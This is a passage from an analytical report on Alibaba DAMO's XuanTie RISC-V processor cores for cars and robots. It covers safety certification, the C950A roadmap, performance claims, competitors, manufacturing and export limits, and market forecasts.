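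Of these uses, a safety island needs the least speed, but it has to keep working reliably while the much larger chip around it fails, so its power supply, clock and connections matter as much as the core. DAMO's claim that the E908A suits all these uses is believable because a small real-time core could do the work, but proving it would require testing chips that use the core.

### What DAMO has left out

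No datasheet or certificate for the E908A seems to have been public by early December 2026. DAMO may give such documents to customers under a confidentiality agreement, which is common for processor IP. Its announcement and the press coverage leave out the following:

- The certifier, and whether an assessor has certified the core at all.
- The exact single-point metric for each grade, the latent-fault metric and the overall failure rate.
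- The clock speed, power consumption and area, as well as the factory process behind any estimate of them.
- The benchmark and the rivals behind the 20% lead.
- The way the core reaches ASIL-D, and whether the customer chooses the grade when designing the chip or can switch it later.
- Any company that has licensed the core, and any date for a first chip.

The most important gap is the lack of a named certifier. A core designer can write that its product "meets" a standard based on its own analysis or on an outside assessor's agreement. Andes, for instance, launched the D23-SE as "designed to meet" both grades 11 months before SGS certified it. The E908A may also be awaiting certification.

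Two pieces of weak evidence support this. Andes, SiFive and Nuclei all publicized their certificates, so DAMO would probably have done so too if it had one. Li estimates that certification takes three to five years, so DAMO would have had to start by October 2023 to finish by the launch. It could have, since it had designed XuanTie cores for years before it announced the R908A in early 2025. If the work began only around that announcement, a full certificate would not be due before 2028.

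Until DAMO names an assessor, "supports the ASIL-B and ASIL-D requirements", as TechNode put it, is the safer description.

### A chipmaker's choice between B and D

If the E908A comes in the two forms that Li's talk suggests, a chipmaker could license it as a single core with software tests for ASIL-B, or as two cores in lockstep for ASIL-D. Based on Li's figures, the ASIL-B form would make the core roughly 10% to 20% larger, and the ASIL-D form would make it about twice as large.

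DAMO has not published the core's area, so assume 0.5 square millimeters before any safety features. The B form then adds 0.05 to 0.10 square millimeters per core and the D form adds 0.5, ignoring the small comparator. The effect depends on the chip:

| Chip (invented sizes) | Area before safety features | Area with B cores | Area with D cores | How much larger the D chip is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
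| Small microcontroller, one core | 10 mm² | 10.05 to 10.10 mm² | 10.5 mm² | About 4% |
| Domain controller, six cores | 20 mm² | 20.3 to 20.6 mm² | 23 mm² | 12% to 13% |
| Self-driving chip with a one-core safety island | 200 mm² | 200.05 to 200.10 mm² | 200.5 mm² | 0.2% |

The saving is too small to matter for the safety island. The chipmaker would almost certainly choose lockstep, which catches transient faults immediately and doesn't require engineers to fit a test library into the software.

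The domain controller is a closer decision. The D version needs at least 2.4 square millimeters more silicon, and its cores use about twice as much power. But the B version has drawbacks that are not in the table. If the tests take up 10% of the running time, the six cores do the work of 5.4. A 100-kilobyte test library would fill about a twentieth of a two-megabyte program memory. The chipmaker or its customer would also have to show that the tests run often enough to catch each fault in time.

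The chipmaker can use six B cores only if no function on the domain controller needs ASIL-D hardware. Otherwise, it could mix the two forms, with four B cores for lights, locks and similar work and two lockstep pairs for the dangerous functions. That chip would measure 21.2 to 21.4 square millimeters, much closer to the B version than to the D version.

One core for both grades would be most useful in a mixed chip. All the cores would use the same instruction set, so the customer would need only one compiler and one version of the operating system, and could move a function from a B core to a D pair without rewriting it. Andes's split-lock D23-SE also lets the same chip run its cores independently or in lockstep. DAMO has not said whether the E908A can do that.

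## The roadmap to the end of 2027: C925A, C930A and C950A for self-driving

The E908A can supervise a self-driving computer, but it is too slow to be the computer's main processor. DAMO plans three faster cores for that job, and Meng named them in the same keynote as the C925A, C930A and C950A, according to 网易. The final A presumably marks a car version of an existing core, as it does in "E908A". DAMO has given a date only for the C950A, around the end of 2027, and does not seem to have said which safety grade any of the three will support.

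Meng told 21世纪经济报道 that the C950A "should" be the first RISC-V product to meet the requirements of both self-driving and the car industry. He expects RISC-V to reach self-driving cars before robots, because self-driving depends more on computing power. He thinks dashboard and multimedia systems will be harder to enter because they rely more on existing software. This is plausible because drivers expect familiar apps on a dashboard screen, while the company that writes a self-driving program can recompile it for a new instruction set.

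If the C925A and C930A come out before the C950A, as the order of their names suggests, the C950A can be first, as he claims, only if the other two are too slow for self-driving or DAMO intends them for supporting work.

The end of 2027 is the date for a licensable core, and a chip takes much longer. 字母榜's *智驾换芯，这次轮到模型说了算* (2026) describes a Chinese chip, the X7 Ultra from the start-up XHEART, which took three years from the first plans in 2023 to its launch. A chipmaker that started at the end of 2027 and took as long would have a chip in late 2030. It could save time by starting with an early version of the core.

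### The processor beside the AI accelerator

Most of the calculation in a neural network consists of multiplying large grids of numbers. A self-driving chip has an accelerator for this, and the general-purpose processor does much of the remaining work. One cycle of the driving software goes roughly like this:

1. The processor collects data from the cameras and radars and lines up the time stamps, so that it does not combine a picture with a radar reading from a different moment.
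2. It passes the data to the accelerator and starts the neural network.
3. The accelerator returns a list of nearby objects or a proposed path.
4. The processor checks the path against fixed rules, such as a minimum distance to the car ahead.
5. It sends the approved path to the controllers for steering and braking.

Each step waits for the one before it, so a slow processor delays the whole cycle. Suppose a cycle takes 100 milliseconds, of which the accelerator uses 60 and the processor 40. Doubling the accelerator's speed cuts the cycle to 70 milliseconds, but even an infinitely fast accelerator could not get it below 40. Extra processor cores help only with work that the software can split up, so the speed of a single core matters. 字母榜 points out that a data center can add more chips when a model grows, while a car has limited space, power and cooling.

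The processor needs a safety grade because it handles the path last. If a fault changes a steering angle after the rule check, the car may follow the wrong path even though the neural network's output was correct.

The fast core may not have to meet ASIL-D alone, because ISO 26262 lets designers split a D requirement between two independent parts, for example by giving each a B requirement. Engineers write each part's grade as "ASIL-B(D)", with the original grade in brackets. A C950A could plan the path while an E908A in a safety island checked it and stopped the car if necessary. But the designers would have to show that no single fault, such as a failing power supply, could disable both cores.

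### The C950 and its smaller relatives

DAMO will base the C950A on the C950, which it launched on March 24, 2026. According to CNX Software's *Alibaba XuanTie C950*, the core runs at up to 3.2 gigahertz and scores more than 22 points per gigahertz on SPECint2006, or about 70 in total. It can decode eight instructions per clock cycle. TrendForce, a market research firm, adds that the pipeline has 16 stages and that the core can track more than 1,000 unfinished instructions.

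The 910, from 2019, had a 12-stage pipeline and tracked up to 192 instructions. The C950 can therefore do much more work while it waits for data, but its longer pipeline probably makes wrong predictions waste more time. It also has more circuits for prediction and tracking, the kind that Li, DAMO's processor architect, described as hard to cover with software tests.

The C950 can connect to a matrix unit, a separate XuanTie design that multiplies blocks of numbers for neural networks. In a self-driving chip, this unit could run small networks or serve as a backup for simple tasks, but it is unlikely to replace the main accelerator.

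Some of the C950's other features would be useful in a car. It can run several operating systems side by side, and software can limit how much cache and memory bandwidth each program uses. That would help a driving program meet its deadlines while less important software runs on the same chip. The core also has a standard way to record hardware errors, although some other circuit must detect them first.

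DAMO designed the C950 to follow RVA23, the RISC-V profile for running standard operating systems. The Linux distribution Ubuntu has supported that profile since April 2026, so customers would not have to start from an operating system written specially for XuanTie.

Meng's figures of 12, 17 and 22 points per gigahertz allow a rough comparison of the three cores behind the roadmap:

| Core | Points per GHz | Score at 2 GHz | Clock needed for a score of 44 |
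|---|---|---|---|
| C925 | 12 | 24 | 3.7 GHz |
| C930 | 17 | 34 | 2.6 GHz |
| C950 | 22 | 44 | 2.0 GHz |

The C925 would have to run at 3.7 gigahertz to match a C950 at 2 gigahertz, and it probably can't run that fast in a hot car. Its advantage is its small size. CNX Software reports that it takes up 66% of the C930's area, and it does 71% as much work per clock cycle. A C925A would therefore suit work that divides easily among many cores, such as preparing images from several cameras.

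According to 21世纪经济报道, the Kunminghu V3 core from the Beijing Institute of Open Source Chip had matched the C950's score of 22 points per gigahertz by October 2026. The institute was already working on a successor with a target of 26.

### The "five times" target

DAMO says the C950A will be five times as fast, but reports differ on the baseline. 每日经济新闻, citing DAMO's WeChat account, says it is existing RISC-V products for cars, as do TechNode and 21世纪经济报道. 网易 says it is "the first-generation product", and uses a Chinese phrase that can mean either five or six times as fast. The WeChat wording is the better guide because it is clearer and comes from DAMO itself.

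If the C950A matched the C950's score of 70, a fivefold gain would imply a baseline of 14, which a core with 7 points per gigahertz would reach at 2 gigahertz. DAMO says the C950 is three times as fast as its C920, which puts the C920 at about 23. The baseline would therefore be well below an older XuanTie core, making a fivefold gain less impressive than it sounds.

The baseline could also be a microcontroller core, such as those Andes and Nuclei sell for cars. DAMO would then be comparing products that do different jobs, because such a core is built for brakes and gateways, and a carmaker would not consider it for the main processor of a self-driving computer.

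网易's "first-generation product" might mean the C925A, the lowest core on the roadmap. But the C950 does only 1.8 times as much work per clock cycle as the C925, so a C950A at 3.2 gigahertz would be five times as fast as the C925A only if the C925A ran at less than 1.2 gigahertz.

NetEase (网易) says the gain is in "overall performance", so DAMO may be comparing whole chips instead of single cores. Suppose the older chip has eight C925 cores at 2 gigahertz. A chip five times as fast would need about 22 C950A cores at the same clock speed, even if the work divided perfectly among them. A customer could build such a chip, but much of the gain would come from having more cores.

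DAMO has not named a baseline product or a benchmark, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the finished core meets the target.

### The cost of heat and safety

The C950's 3.2 gigahertz is for a server core, and running such a core is harder in a car. Car chips are commonly required to work in air between −40 and 105 degrees Celsius. Hot transistors leak more current, which produces more heat, and a car has less cooling than a data center. The chip must also last many years, so designers avoid the high voltages that allow the fastest clock speeds.

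DAMO has not published a clock speed for the C950A. The following table assumes that the core keeps the C950's 22 points per gigahertz:

| Clock speed | Score of one core | Baseline if this is a fivefold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 GHz | 70 | 14 |
| 2.6 GHz | 57 | 11 |
| 2.0 GHz | 44 | 9 |

The real loss would be slightly smaller, because a slower core spends fewer clock cycles waiting for memory. Even so, a C950A at 2 gigahertz would be about a third slower than the C950, and DAMO could call it five times as fast only by choosing a very slow baseline.

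Safety mechanisms could reduce performance more than the lower clock speed does. A chip with eight cores at 2.6 gigahertz has a combined score of 457 at best, which falls to 229 if the cores run in lockstep pairs. Gasgoo reported Li's figure of 10% to 20% more area for ASIL-B, but that was for microcontrollers. A core with a 16-stage pipeline that can hold over 1,000 unfinished instructions has far more internal states to test.

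Certification may not be complete by the end of 2027 either. Li estimates that it takes three to five years, so to finish in time, DAMO would have had to start by the end of 2024, more than a year before it launched the C950. It may be able to reuse parts of the process it set up for the E908A. Otherwise, the core released in 2027 could be a finished design that isn't yet certified.

### A language model on 64 cores

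The most detailed claim about the C950's speed in real use is about running a language model, which has little to do with driving. In August 2026 DAMO announced that the core could run Qwen3.8-27B, an open Alibaba language model with 27 billion parameters, without a graphics processor. The system produced 30 tokens (words or parts of words) a second and took up to 1.9 seconds to produce the first. ITBear科技资讯's *玄铁RISC-V处理器助力Qwen3.8-27B 高效适配 推动大模型多场景落地应用* (2026) gives the speed for a "64-core configuration".

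The matrix unit did the large multiplications, which make up most of the model's computation. Vector instructions did steps such as scaling values to a common range, and the ordinary part of each core controlled the sequence and handled irregular calculations. XuanTie's software library also rearranged the model's parameters in advance so that the cores spent less time moving data.

#### Chip or simulation

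It is unclear whether the model ran on a real chip. 钟 (2026), in *阿里玄铁C950成全球首款原生运行27B大模型的RISC-V服务器CPU*, calls the speed "measured" and describes a 64-core chip that TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, makes on its 5-nanometer process. But the article treats the C950 as a chip throughout, although DAMO sells it as a core, so the hardware details could come from a planned configuration.

ITBear科技资讯 also refers to tests, but the only chips it names as running the model are Rockchip's RK1828 and 江原科技's D20. Both contain XuanTie processors, though the article does not say that either uses the C950. Neither article names a chipmaker or a server for the 64-core system.

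Later reports do not show whether DAMO measured the 30 tokens a second on a chip. 21世纪经济报道 lists the C950 among processors that companies had shown, sent to the factory, switched on or put into use, without saying which applies to it. Meng said in October that many RISC-V servers were ready to demonstrate, but he expected server products with the C950 only in 2027. DAMO could have had a test chip by August, since companies often make one before a product is ready. Or it could have simulated a small part of the system and calculated the speed of 64 cores from that. Since no chip is named, the figure is better treated as DAMO's estimate for a 64-core design than as a test result.

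#### The memory it would need

The claim can still be checked against memory speed. vLLM's *Qwen3.8-27B*, a guide to running the model, describes it as "dense", meaning that it uses all 27 billion parameters on every pass. The parameters are too large to fit in the cache, so the system has to read nearly all of them from main memory each time. The speed of that memory therefore limits the number of tokens per second.

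The model also has a built-in way to draft several tokens ahead. The main model then checks the drafts together in one pass, so it can sometimes produce two or more tokens for each reading of the parameters. Neither article about the demonstration says whether DAMO used this method, or how many bits it used to store each parameter. The required bandwidth for 30 tokens a second depends on both:

| Bits per parameter | Data read per pass | One token per pass | Two tokens per pass |
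|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54 GB | 1,620 GB/s | 810 GB/s |
| 8 | 27 GB | 810 GB/s | 405 GB/s |
| 4 | 13.5 GB | 405 GB/s | about 200 GB/s |

A server with eight channels of fast DDR5 memory has a theoretical maximum memory bandwidth of about 410 gigabytes a second, and real programs get less. The system could therefore reach 30 tokens a second with 4-bit parameters and some drafting, but with 16-bit parameters it would need a much more expensive kind of memory.

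Results on other hardware support this. AMD (2026) ran the same model at up to 24.5 tokens a second on a PC processor whose memory delivers at most 256 gigabytes a second. AMD says the model needs about 24 gigabytes of memory, which is too little for 8-bit parameters, so its version must have used fewer bits. At 4 bits and one token per pass, the memory would have had to deliver 331 gigabytes a second. Since that exceeds its limit, AMD's drafting method must have produced at least 1.3 tokens per pass. At 1.3 tokens per pass, the C950 system would need roughly 310 gigabytes a second.

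ITBear科技资讯 also reports 7.2 tokens a second on the same hardware for a much larger Qwen model. Going by its name, the model has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion of them for each token. At 4 bits and one token per pass, that speed requires reading 342 gigabytes a second from memory, close to the 405 for the smaller model. The two speeds are therefore consistent, which makes DAMO's figures more believable, though they would also be consistent if DAMO had calculated both from the same assumed memory speed.

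The larger model would take up about 1.2 terabytes even at 4 bits, so the system must be a server. A car computer has far less memory, and it is usually slower. Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor, a robot computer related to its newest car chip, has a maximum memory bandwidth of 273 gigabytes a second, which the processor shares with the accelerator.

The demonstration is therefore weak evidence that the C950A suits self-driving. It mostly tested the matrix unit, the memory and the software library, while a self-driving chip would do that work on its accelerator. The 1.9-second wait would be acceptable in a voice assistant but is far too long for driving decisions, since a car at 100 kilometers an hour travels about 53 meters in that time.

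### Arm, MIPS and Tenstorrent

The C950A's main competition in self-driving computers is Arm. Nvidia's Orin chip, which Chinese carmakers have used since 2022, has up to 12 Arm Cortex-A78AE cores. Arm designed these cores for cars, with a split-lock mode for functions up to ASIL-D. Nvidia's newer Thor chip uses a faster Arm core, the Neoverse V3AE. DAMO would have to persuade chipmakers to give up cores that already have safety documents and several years of use on the road.

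Nvidia has lost share in the Chinese market for chips in self-driving domain controllers, according to figures from the market tracker NE时代 cited by 字母榜. Its share fell from 52.93% in the first eight months of 2025 to 37.91% in the same period of 2026. The combined share of chips that the carmakers NIO, Xpeng and Li Auto designed for themselves rose from 1.27% to 8.24%, a gain of less than half of what Nvidia lost. The rest went to other suppliers.

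These carmakers could be customers for DAMO, because a company that designs its own chip also chooses the processor core. But a carmaker that leaves Nvidia can stay on the same instruction set by licensing cores from Arm, which lets it keep more of its existing software.

The P8700 from MIPS, an American company that switched to RISC-V from its own instruction set, is the clearest challenge to Meng's claim among RISC-V cores. MIPS launched this fast out-of-order core for driver assistance and self-driving in October 2024 and called it the first of its kind. MIPS designed it to meet ASIL-B(D). The P8700 is very close to Meng's description of the C950A, which is due more than three years after the P8700's launch.

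The Israeli company Mobileye supported the launch. Its driver-assistance chips had long used the older MIPS instruction set, but in January 2022 it had already announced a RISC-V chip for self-driving, the EyeQ Ultra, which was to have 12 RISC-V cores and enter production in 2025. Mobileye later built its self-driving systems around another chip, the EyeQ6 High, which uses MIPS. The announcement shows that a major supplier had chosen RISC-V for self-driving by 2022, but not that the chip reached customers' cars.

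Tenstorrent, a North American designer of AI chips and RISC-V cores, also has a car product, the Tensix NEO Auto. Its vice president Aniket Saha said at the Shenzhen summit that the product came out of demand from carmakers and complies with ISO 26262, according to 21世纪经济报道. Tensix is an AI accelerator that contains small RISC-V processors to move data and start calculations. It would work beside a core like the C950A, not replace it, so it weakens Meng's claim only if the claim is read most broadly, to mean that no RISC-V product for self-driving meets car standards. Tenstorrent also licenses a fast general-purpose core called Ascalon, and a car version of that would compete directly with the C950A.

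Meng's claim is wrong if it refers to core designs, because MIPS launched one for the same purpose in 2024. It could still come true if it refers to a finished chip in a self-driving car on sale, but a DAMO customer would have to build that chip before any of its rivals' customers do.

### Who could manufacture the chip

DAMO can finish designing the C950A without a factory, but its customers need one to make chips that use the core. The C950's published speed assumes a 5-nanometer process. TSMC and Samsung both offer versions of that process for cars, but they use American equipment and software, so US export rules apply to what they make for Chinese companies.

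Two sets of rules matter most. Under the first, from 2023, a manufacturer needs a US license to ship AI chips above a certain speed to China, including chips for cars. The limit is a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's trillions of operations a second (TOPS) by the number of bits in each value. A chip that works with 8-bit numbers reaches the limit at 600 TOPS. XHEART advertises 700 TOPS for the X7 Ultra, which would give a score of 5,600 with 8-bit numbers but only 2,800 with 4-bit numbers.

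The second rule, from January 2025, applies to factories. If a Chinese company orders a chip made on a process of roughly 16 nanometers or below, the factory must assume it is a restricted AI chip. The factory can drop that assumption if the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors and either the factory packages it outside China or another approved company packages it. In 2027, the limit rises to 35 billion for chips without high-bandwidth memory, a fast memory used in AI servers.

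A few C950A cores would make up only a small part of 30 billion transistors. The accelerator and its memory circuits take up much more of a self-driving chip. NIO says its 5-nanometer NX9031 has more than 50 billion transistors. A Chinese chipmaker could therefore have TSMC or Samsung make a mid-range chip with the C950A fairly easily, while a top-range chip might need a US license. The factory rule depends on where the chip's designer is headquartered, so a European company that licensed the same core would face fewer obstacles.

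The United States has changed its chip rules often, so the limits could change again before a customer has a C950A chip ready to manufacture. A chipmaker has to choose a manufacturing process early, because moving a finished layout to another process means redoing much of the work.

Using SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, could avoid the dependence on TSMC and Samsung. SMIC has made 7-nanometer chips for Huawei since 2023, but it cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which makes small transistors more expensive to produce. TSMC said its 5-nanometer process was about 15% faster than its 7-nanometer one at the same power. If SMIC's process lagged by the same amount, the C950's clock speed would fall from 3.2 to about 2.8 gigahertz and its score from 70 to 61, before accounting for heat. The chip's designer would also have to compete with Huawei and other AI companies for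 SMIC's limited capacity, and SMIC would have to show that the process is reliable enough for cars.

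## The roadmap for robots

DAMO's roadmap covers self-driving cars and "embodied AI", meaning AI that controls a physical machine such as a robot. NetEase (网易) lists the same three cores for both and none designed only for robots. How useful such fast cores would be in a robot depends on how the robot divides its computing.

### The "brain" and the "cerebellum"

Chinese engineers often call a robot's two main computers the "brain" and the "cerebellum". The brain recognizes objects, interprets instructions and plans what to do. The cerebellum, named after the part of the human brain that coordinates movement, turns the plan into motor commands and keeps the robot balanced.

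The planning computer resembles the main computer of a self-driving car, with a fast application core beside an AI accelerator, so it would use the C950A. The motion controller runs much smaller programs but has to finish them on time. If it recalculates the force on each leg every millisecond, a core that always takes 0.8 milliseconds would finish in time, while one that usually takes 0.2 but occasionally takes 3 would miss several corrections. A microcontroller core like the E908A suits this work better than a C950A.

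Cheng Yi, co-founder and technology chief of the robot maker 零次方机器人 (Zerith), told 21世纪经济报道 that a robot has to combine several time scales in one system:

| Job | Time per cycle | Likely core |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a task into steps | Hundreds of milliseconds to seconds | Application core with an accelerator |
| Choosing the next movement with an action model | Tens to hundreds of milliseconds | Application core with an accelerator |
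| Adjusting to contact | Faster, but Cheng gave no figure (about 1 millisecond is common in motor control) | Microcontroller core |

The action model in the second row is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements.

When a robot has to fetch a paper cup of water, for example, the planning software spends about a second producing a list of steps: walk to the table, grasp the cup, lift it and carry it back. For the grasp, the action model receives new camera images every 100 milliseconds and produces the next short stretch of the hand's path.

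If the fingers close at 5 centimeters a second and keep closing until the action model's next output, they could travel another 5 millimeters after touching the cup, enough to crush it. A controller that reads the force sensors every millisecond can react after the fingers have moved 0.05 millimeters.

But the controller can't manage the grasp alone. Its sensors measure the force on the fingertips but can't detect whether the cup is paper or china, so the action model has to set a force limit in advance. If the cup tips over, the controller has to report the failed grasp so that the planning software can make a new list of steps. And because of delays between the computers, if someone moves the cup after the camera takes its picture, the controller may guide the hand precisely to the cup's old position.

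Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, said the bottleneck for robots is in the "last few centimeters" (网易智能, *王兴兴谈具身智能"ChatGPT时刻"*, 2026). Zhao Hang, technology chief of another robot company, 星海图 (Galaxea), made a related point about time at a robotics conference in November, saying "the world won't wait for the model" (邓, *CoRL 2026 青年最高荣誉唯一华人得主清华赵行*, 2026).

Running an action model quickly enough inside a robot is still hard. 机器之心's *让VLA真正跑上机器人* (2026) explains that these models, which have up to several billion parameters, run without much trouble on a workstation with a powerful graphics card, but a robot's own computer is much slower. A team at Peking University released software called Jetson-PI that raised the control frequency on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a common robot computer, to 8.66 times its previous rate. A cycle that took 500 milliseconds before would take about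 58, moving from the slow part of Cheng's range for action models to near the fast end.

The two computers can share a chip. The Hangzhou company 华睿智普 puts high-level decisions and real-time motion control on one chip, according to 科学网's *双脑同芯* (2026). Its larger chip, for heavy humanoids, runs action models and plans complex tasks, while a smaller one mainly handles motion control and reading sensors. A single chip shortens the path between planning and movement. But both parts may share memory and a power supply, so the designers have to make sure that a heavy neural network workload cannot delay the motors.

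### Where RISC-V could enter first

Meng sees openings for RISC-V in both a robot's brain and its cerebellum, though he expects self-driving to come first. Cheng considers it reasonable for now to keep the established main computer and use RISC-V in areas such as communication and control.

Cheng's reason is that these parts have clear functions and connections to the rest of the robot, so a company can quickly show whether the change was worthwhile. A joint controller, for example, receives a target position and returns the measured one. Engineers can replace its chip with a RISC-V chip, send the same commands and compare the delay, power use and price. If the results are poor, they can put the old chip back without changing the action model.

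Replacing the main computer is a much bigger job because the robot maker has to move the operating system, camera drivers and AI libraries, then check that the robot still behaves as before. It may also lose software written for the old hardware. Jetson-PI achieved an 8.66-fold gain through software on an existing Nvidia computer, while DAMO is targeting a fivefold gain from its new C950A core. The figures measure different things, but a robot maker that leaves Nvidia for a faster core could easily end up with a slower robot if it loses that kind of software.

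Some of this software is becoming available on RISC-V. Matt Langman, a senior vice president at SiFive, said at the summit that Nvidia's CUDA and AMD's ROCm, which programs use to run calculations on each company's graphics processors, now work with RISC-V processors. He was talking about data centers, where a server builder can choose the main processor and the graphics card separately. A robot maker can't replace only the Arm cores in Nvidia's Jetson, because they are on the same chip as the graphics processor. To offer robot makers RISC-V cores instead, a chipmaker would have to build a rival to the whole chip.

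Sun Yanbang, co-founder of the RISC-V chip company SpacemiT (进迭时空), made a detailed case for RISC-V in the brain at the same summit. Meng's published remarks do not include one. Sun said that x86 and Arm have so much software in PCs, phones and ordinary servers that replacing a working system may not be worthwhile. A new architecture is easier to introduce in robots, he argued, because the industry has not yet settled on their hardware, mix of processors or software. He expects the next important kind of computer to be a robot in a broad sense, meaning any device that runs its own models and completes tasks by itself.

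Chinese robot makers may also want a main computer that does not depend on foreign suppliers. Xinhua's *搭载全国产化电子架构的具身智能机器人亮相* (2026) reports that a robot with electronics made entirely in China was shown in Yichang in September. Its designers isolate motion control from AI computing and present the system as a complete replacement for foreign ones. In tests by a state research center, the robot kept running after network attacks, planted viruses and damage to its joints, while robots with conventional electronics shut down or went out of control.

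The report gives no test figures and does not name the chips or their instruction set, so it is evidence of demand for Chinese electronics but not for RISC-V in particular. A Chinese company can also design a robot chip around licensed Arm cores, although it then depends on a foreign core supplier.

Meng and Sun both work for companies that would profit if robots used RISC-V processors. Cheng's company builds robots, so it has more reason to care whether the finished machine works. But Meng acknowledged in March that RISC-V had long suffered from weak performance and software barriers, as 李 reported.

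He Ning, ESWIN's technology chief, sells RISC-V chips too, but his view of robots gives some support to Cheng's. He argued that large AI models have turned understanding and decision-making into capabilities that developers can call on when needed, so the bottleneck is shifting to perception, control, energy use, quick response and reliability. Several of these are the motion controller's job. Brain-inspired chips, which imitate nerve cells to save power, are also entering robots through perception and low-level control, according to 雷峰网's *WRC2026* (2026).

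The disagreement is partly about timing, because Cheng's advice is for the near term and Meng gave no date for robots. Cheng's order seems more likely for the next few years. The C950A is due around the end of 2027, and a chip that uses it could take until 2030. Wang, the Unitree founder, said in August 2026 that robots' "ChatGPT moment" could come in two to three years at the earliest, meaning mid-2028 to mid-2029. If he is right and robot makers then standardize on the computers they already use, much of the openness Sun describes could be gone before the first C950A chip arrives.

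### The market for "embodied-AI chips"

RISC-V already has a surprisingly large share of what the research firm Frost & Sullivan calls China's embodied-AI chip market. The numbers come from the prospectus for ESWIN's stock market listing, which 21世纪经济报道 quotes:

| | 2021 | 2025 | 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market size, billion yuan | 34.1 | 129.7 | 387.7 |
| RISC-V | 1.7% | 10.7% | 28.2% |
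| Arm | Not given | 49% | 41% |
| x86 | Not given | 40% | 31% |

The newspaper does not make clear which years the Arm and x86 shares are for, but they add up to about 100% with RISC-V's share only for 2025 and 2030. 钛媒体 reports the same RISC-V shares from the same research, so its article is not independent confirmation.

The percentages are probably shares of revenue. If so, RISC-V chips earned about 13.9 billion yuan in this market in 2025 and would earn 109 billion in 2030, nearly eight times as much. An earlier draft of ESWIN's prospectus (2026) supports this reading. It gives RISC-V's shares of two markets in 2024, embodied AI and "smart devices" such as home electronics. Multiplying each share by the size of its market and adding the results gives 14.2 billion yuan, fairly close to the draft's figure of 16.1 billion for all chips with RISC-V as the main processor.

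Most of this money has little to do with robots. The draft defines embodied-AI chips as products that help a device sense its surroundings, make decisions and act, and names cars, robots and industry as the main uses. In one place it also lists data centers and mobile phone base stations as applications. Of the 103.8 billion yuan spent in 2024, 82.3 billion went on computing chips and 16.4 billion on "interconnect" chips, which include parts for Wi-Fi and mobile networks. The amounts may also cover more than chips, because ESWIN Computing's *A RISC-V Oriented Chip Product Provider* uses "chip products" to mean chips, chipsets and circuit boards and their essential software.

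The draft gives no separate figure for robots, but a rough calculation shows that it must be small. If Chinese companies had sold 100,000 humanoid robots in 2025, far more than they did, with 20,000 yuan of chips in each, those chips would have been worth 2 billion yuan, or 1.5% of the market. China makes more than 30 million vehicles a year, and 3,000 yuan of chips in each would come to over 90 billion yuan. The 40% share for x86 also suggests that the market includes many industrial computers or servers, since few cars use x86 processors.

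RISC-V could therefore reach 28.2% without running any humanoid's main computer. A motor controller or a Wi-Fi chip with a RISC-V core would count toward the total, so the forecast is equally compatible with Cheng's view and Meng's. The three largest Chinese sellers of RISC-V chips in 2024, which the draft describes but does not name, were a maker of wireless audio chips, an internet-of-things company and a maker of video chips, in that order. Their products also suggest that RISC-V could reach the forecast figure through chips other than a humanoid's main computer. The ranking covers smart devices as well as embodied AI, and leaves out income from licensing cores, which is how DAMO sells XuanTie.

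The forecast deserves some caution. ESWIN paid Frost & Sullivan 600,000 yuan for the research, although the draft says the firm worked independently. RISC-V's share in the draft also rises by 3.2 to 3.4 percentage points every year from 2025 to 2029, which looks more like an extended trend than a prediction based on particular products. However, RISC-V's share in 2025 was 10.7%, slightly above the draft's estimate of 10.3%.

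### What DAMO has said about robots

DAMO's public plans for robots are much less detailed than its plans for cars. In March it listed "high-end robots" among the uses of the C950, and its October roadmap grouped self-driving with embodied AI. Reports of the roadmap do not mention how many motors a XuanTie-based controller could handle, how quickly it would respond or how fast a C950A could run an action model, and they do not name a robot maker as a partner.

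DAMO has also not named a core for the cerebellum. The E908A is the obvious candidate, but all the uses that DAMO lists for it are in cars. Its safety grades would not automatically apply to robots, because ISO 26262 covers only road vehicles. A chipmaker could reuse much of the fault analysis but would need to meet other standards, such as IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard on which ISO 26262 is based.

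A walking robot also needs to respond to faults differently from a car. A car can usually slow down and stop, but a humanoid that cuts power to its legs falls over, perhaps onto someone. If two cores in lockstep disagree, the usual response is to block their outputs and reset them, which could cause such a fall. The robot would need a third core or a backup controller that can keep it balanced or lower it to the ground.

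A RISC-V humanoid robot on display at the October summit could turn sideways to avoid obstacles and hold a conversation with visitors, according to 证券日报's *聚力开源“芯”生态 国产算力谋破局* (2026). The newspaper does not name the robot's maker or the supplier of its core, or say whether RISC-V ran the planning, the movement or both. It describes XuanTie separately, as a Chinese core design that car and robot companies could choose. Robots were also less prominent than cars in the program, sharing a session with industrial equipment while car electronics had its own, as Design & Reuse's *Sound Ecosystem and Scenario Breakthroughs* shows.

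No company seems to have publicly identified a XuanTie core in a humanoid robot by early December 2026. The closest candidates for planning are Rockchip's RK1828 and 江原科技's D20. ITBear科技资讯 named these two chips with XuanTie processors as running Alibaba's language model, but its article does not mention a robot that uses them. Simpler robots, such as robot vacuum cleaners, may already contain some of the billions of small chips with XuanTie cores, but their makers have little reason to advertise which core controls the wheels.

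## October to December 2026: carmakers' plans and the obstacles to adoption

In Shanghai on November 19, 2026, a month after DAMO launched the E908A, Chinese carmakers talked publicly about putting the AURIX RC1, a RISC-V microcontroller from the German company Infineon, into production. Infineon leads the market for car microcontrollers with a share of almost 29%, according to heise online's *RISC-V for cars*. The company had previously used its own TriCore design and Arm cores.

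By early December, it seems that no chipmaker had announced a license for the E908A and no assessor had announced a certificate. The RC1 is therefore a useful guide to what a chip with an E908A would compete against and how long such a chip might take to reach a car.

### Infineon's AURIX RC1

Infineon announced the RC1 on November 4 and plans to supply samples in the first half of 2027, according to 东方财富网's *英飞凌计划推出首款采用开放标准指令集架构RISC-V的MCU平台* (2026). The RC1 is a family of chips with up to twelve 32-bit cores, up to 40 megabytes of built-in memory and a parallel unit for small AI programs. 电子产品世界's *英飞凌推出全新AURIX RC1，重新定义面向软件定义汽车与物理AI的实时计算与控制* (2026) adds that Infineon designed it for uses up to ASIL-D and also plans a line with 64-bit processing.

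Zhong Xiaolong, a vice president at Infineon, said the RC1's uses include body functions, battery management, braking, steering, powertrain and safety monitoring for driver assistance. He also named zone control, in which one computer runs the electronics in a part of the car. Some versions include an Ethernet switch, which suits them to gateways. The RC1 covers most of the jobs DAMO proposes for the E908A.

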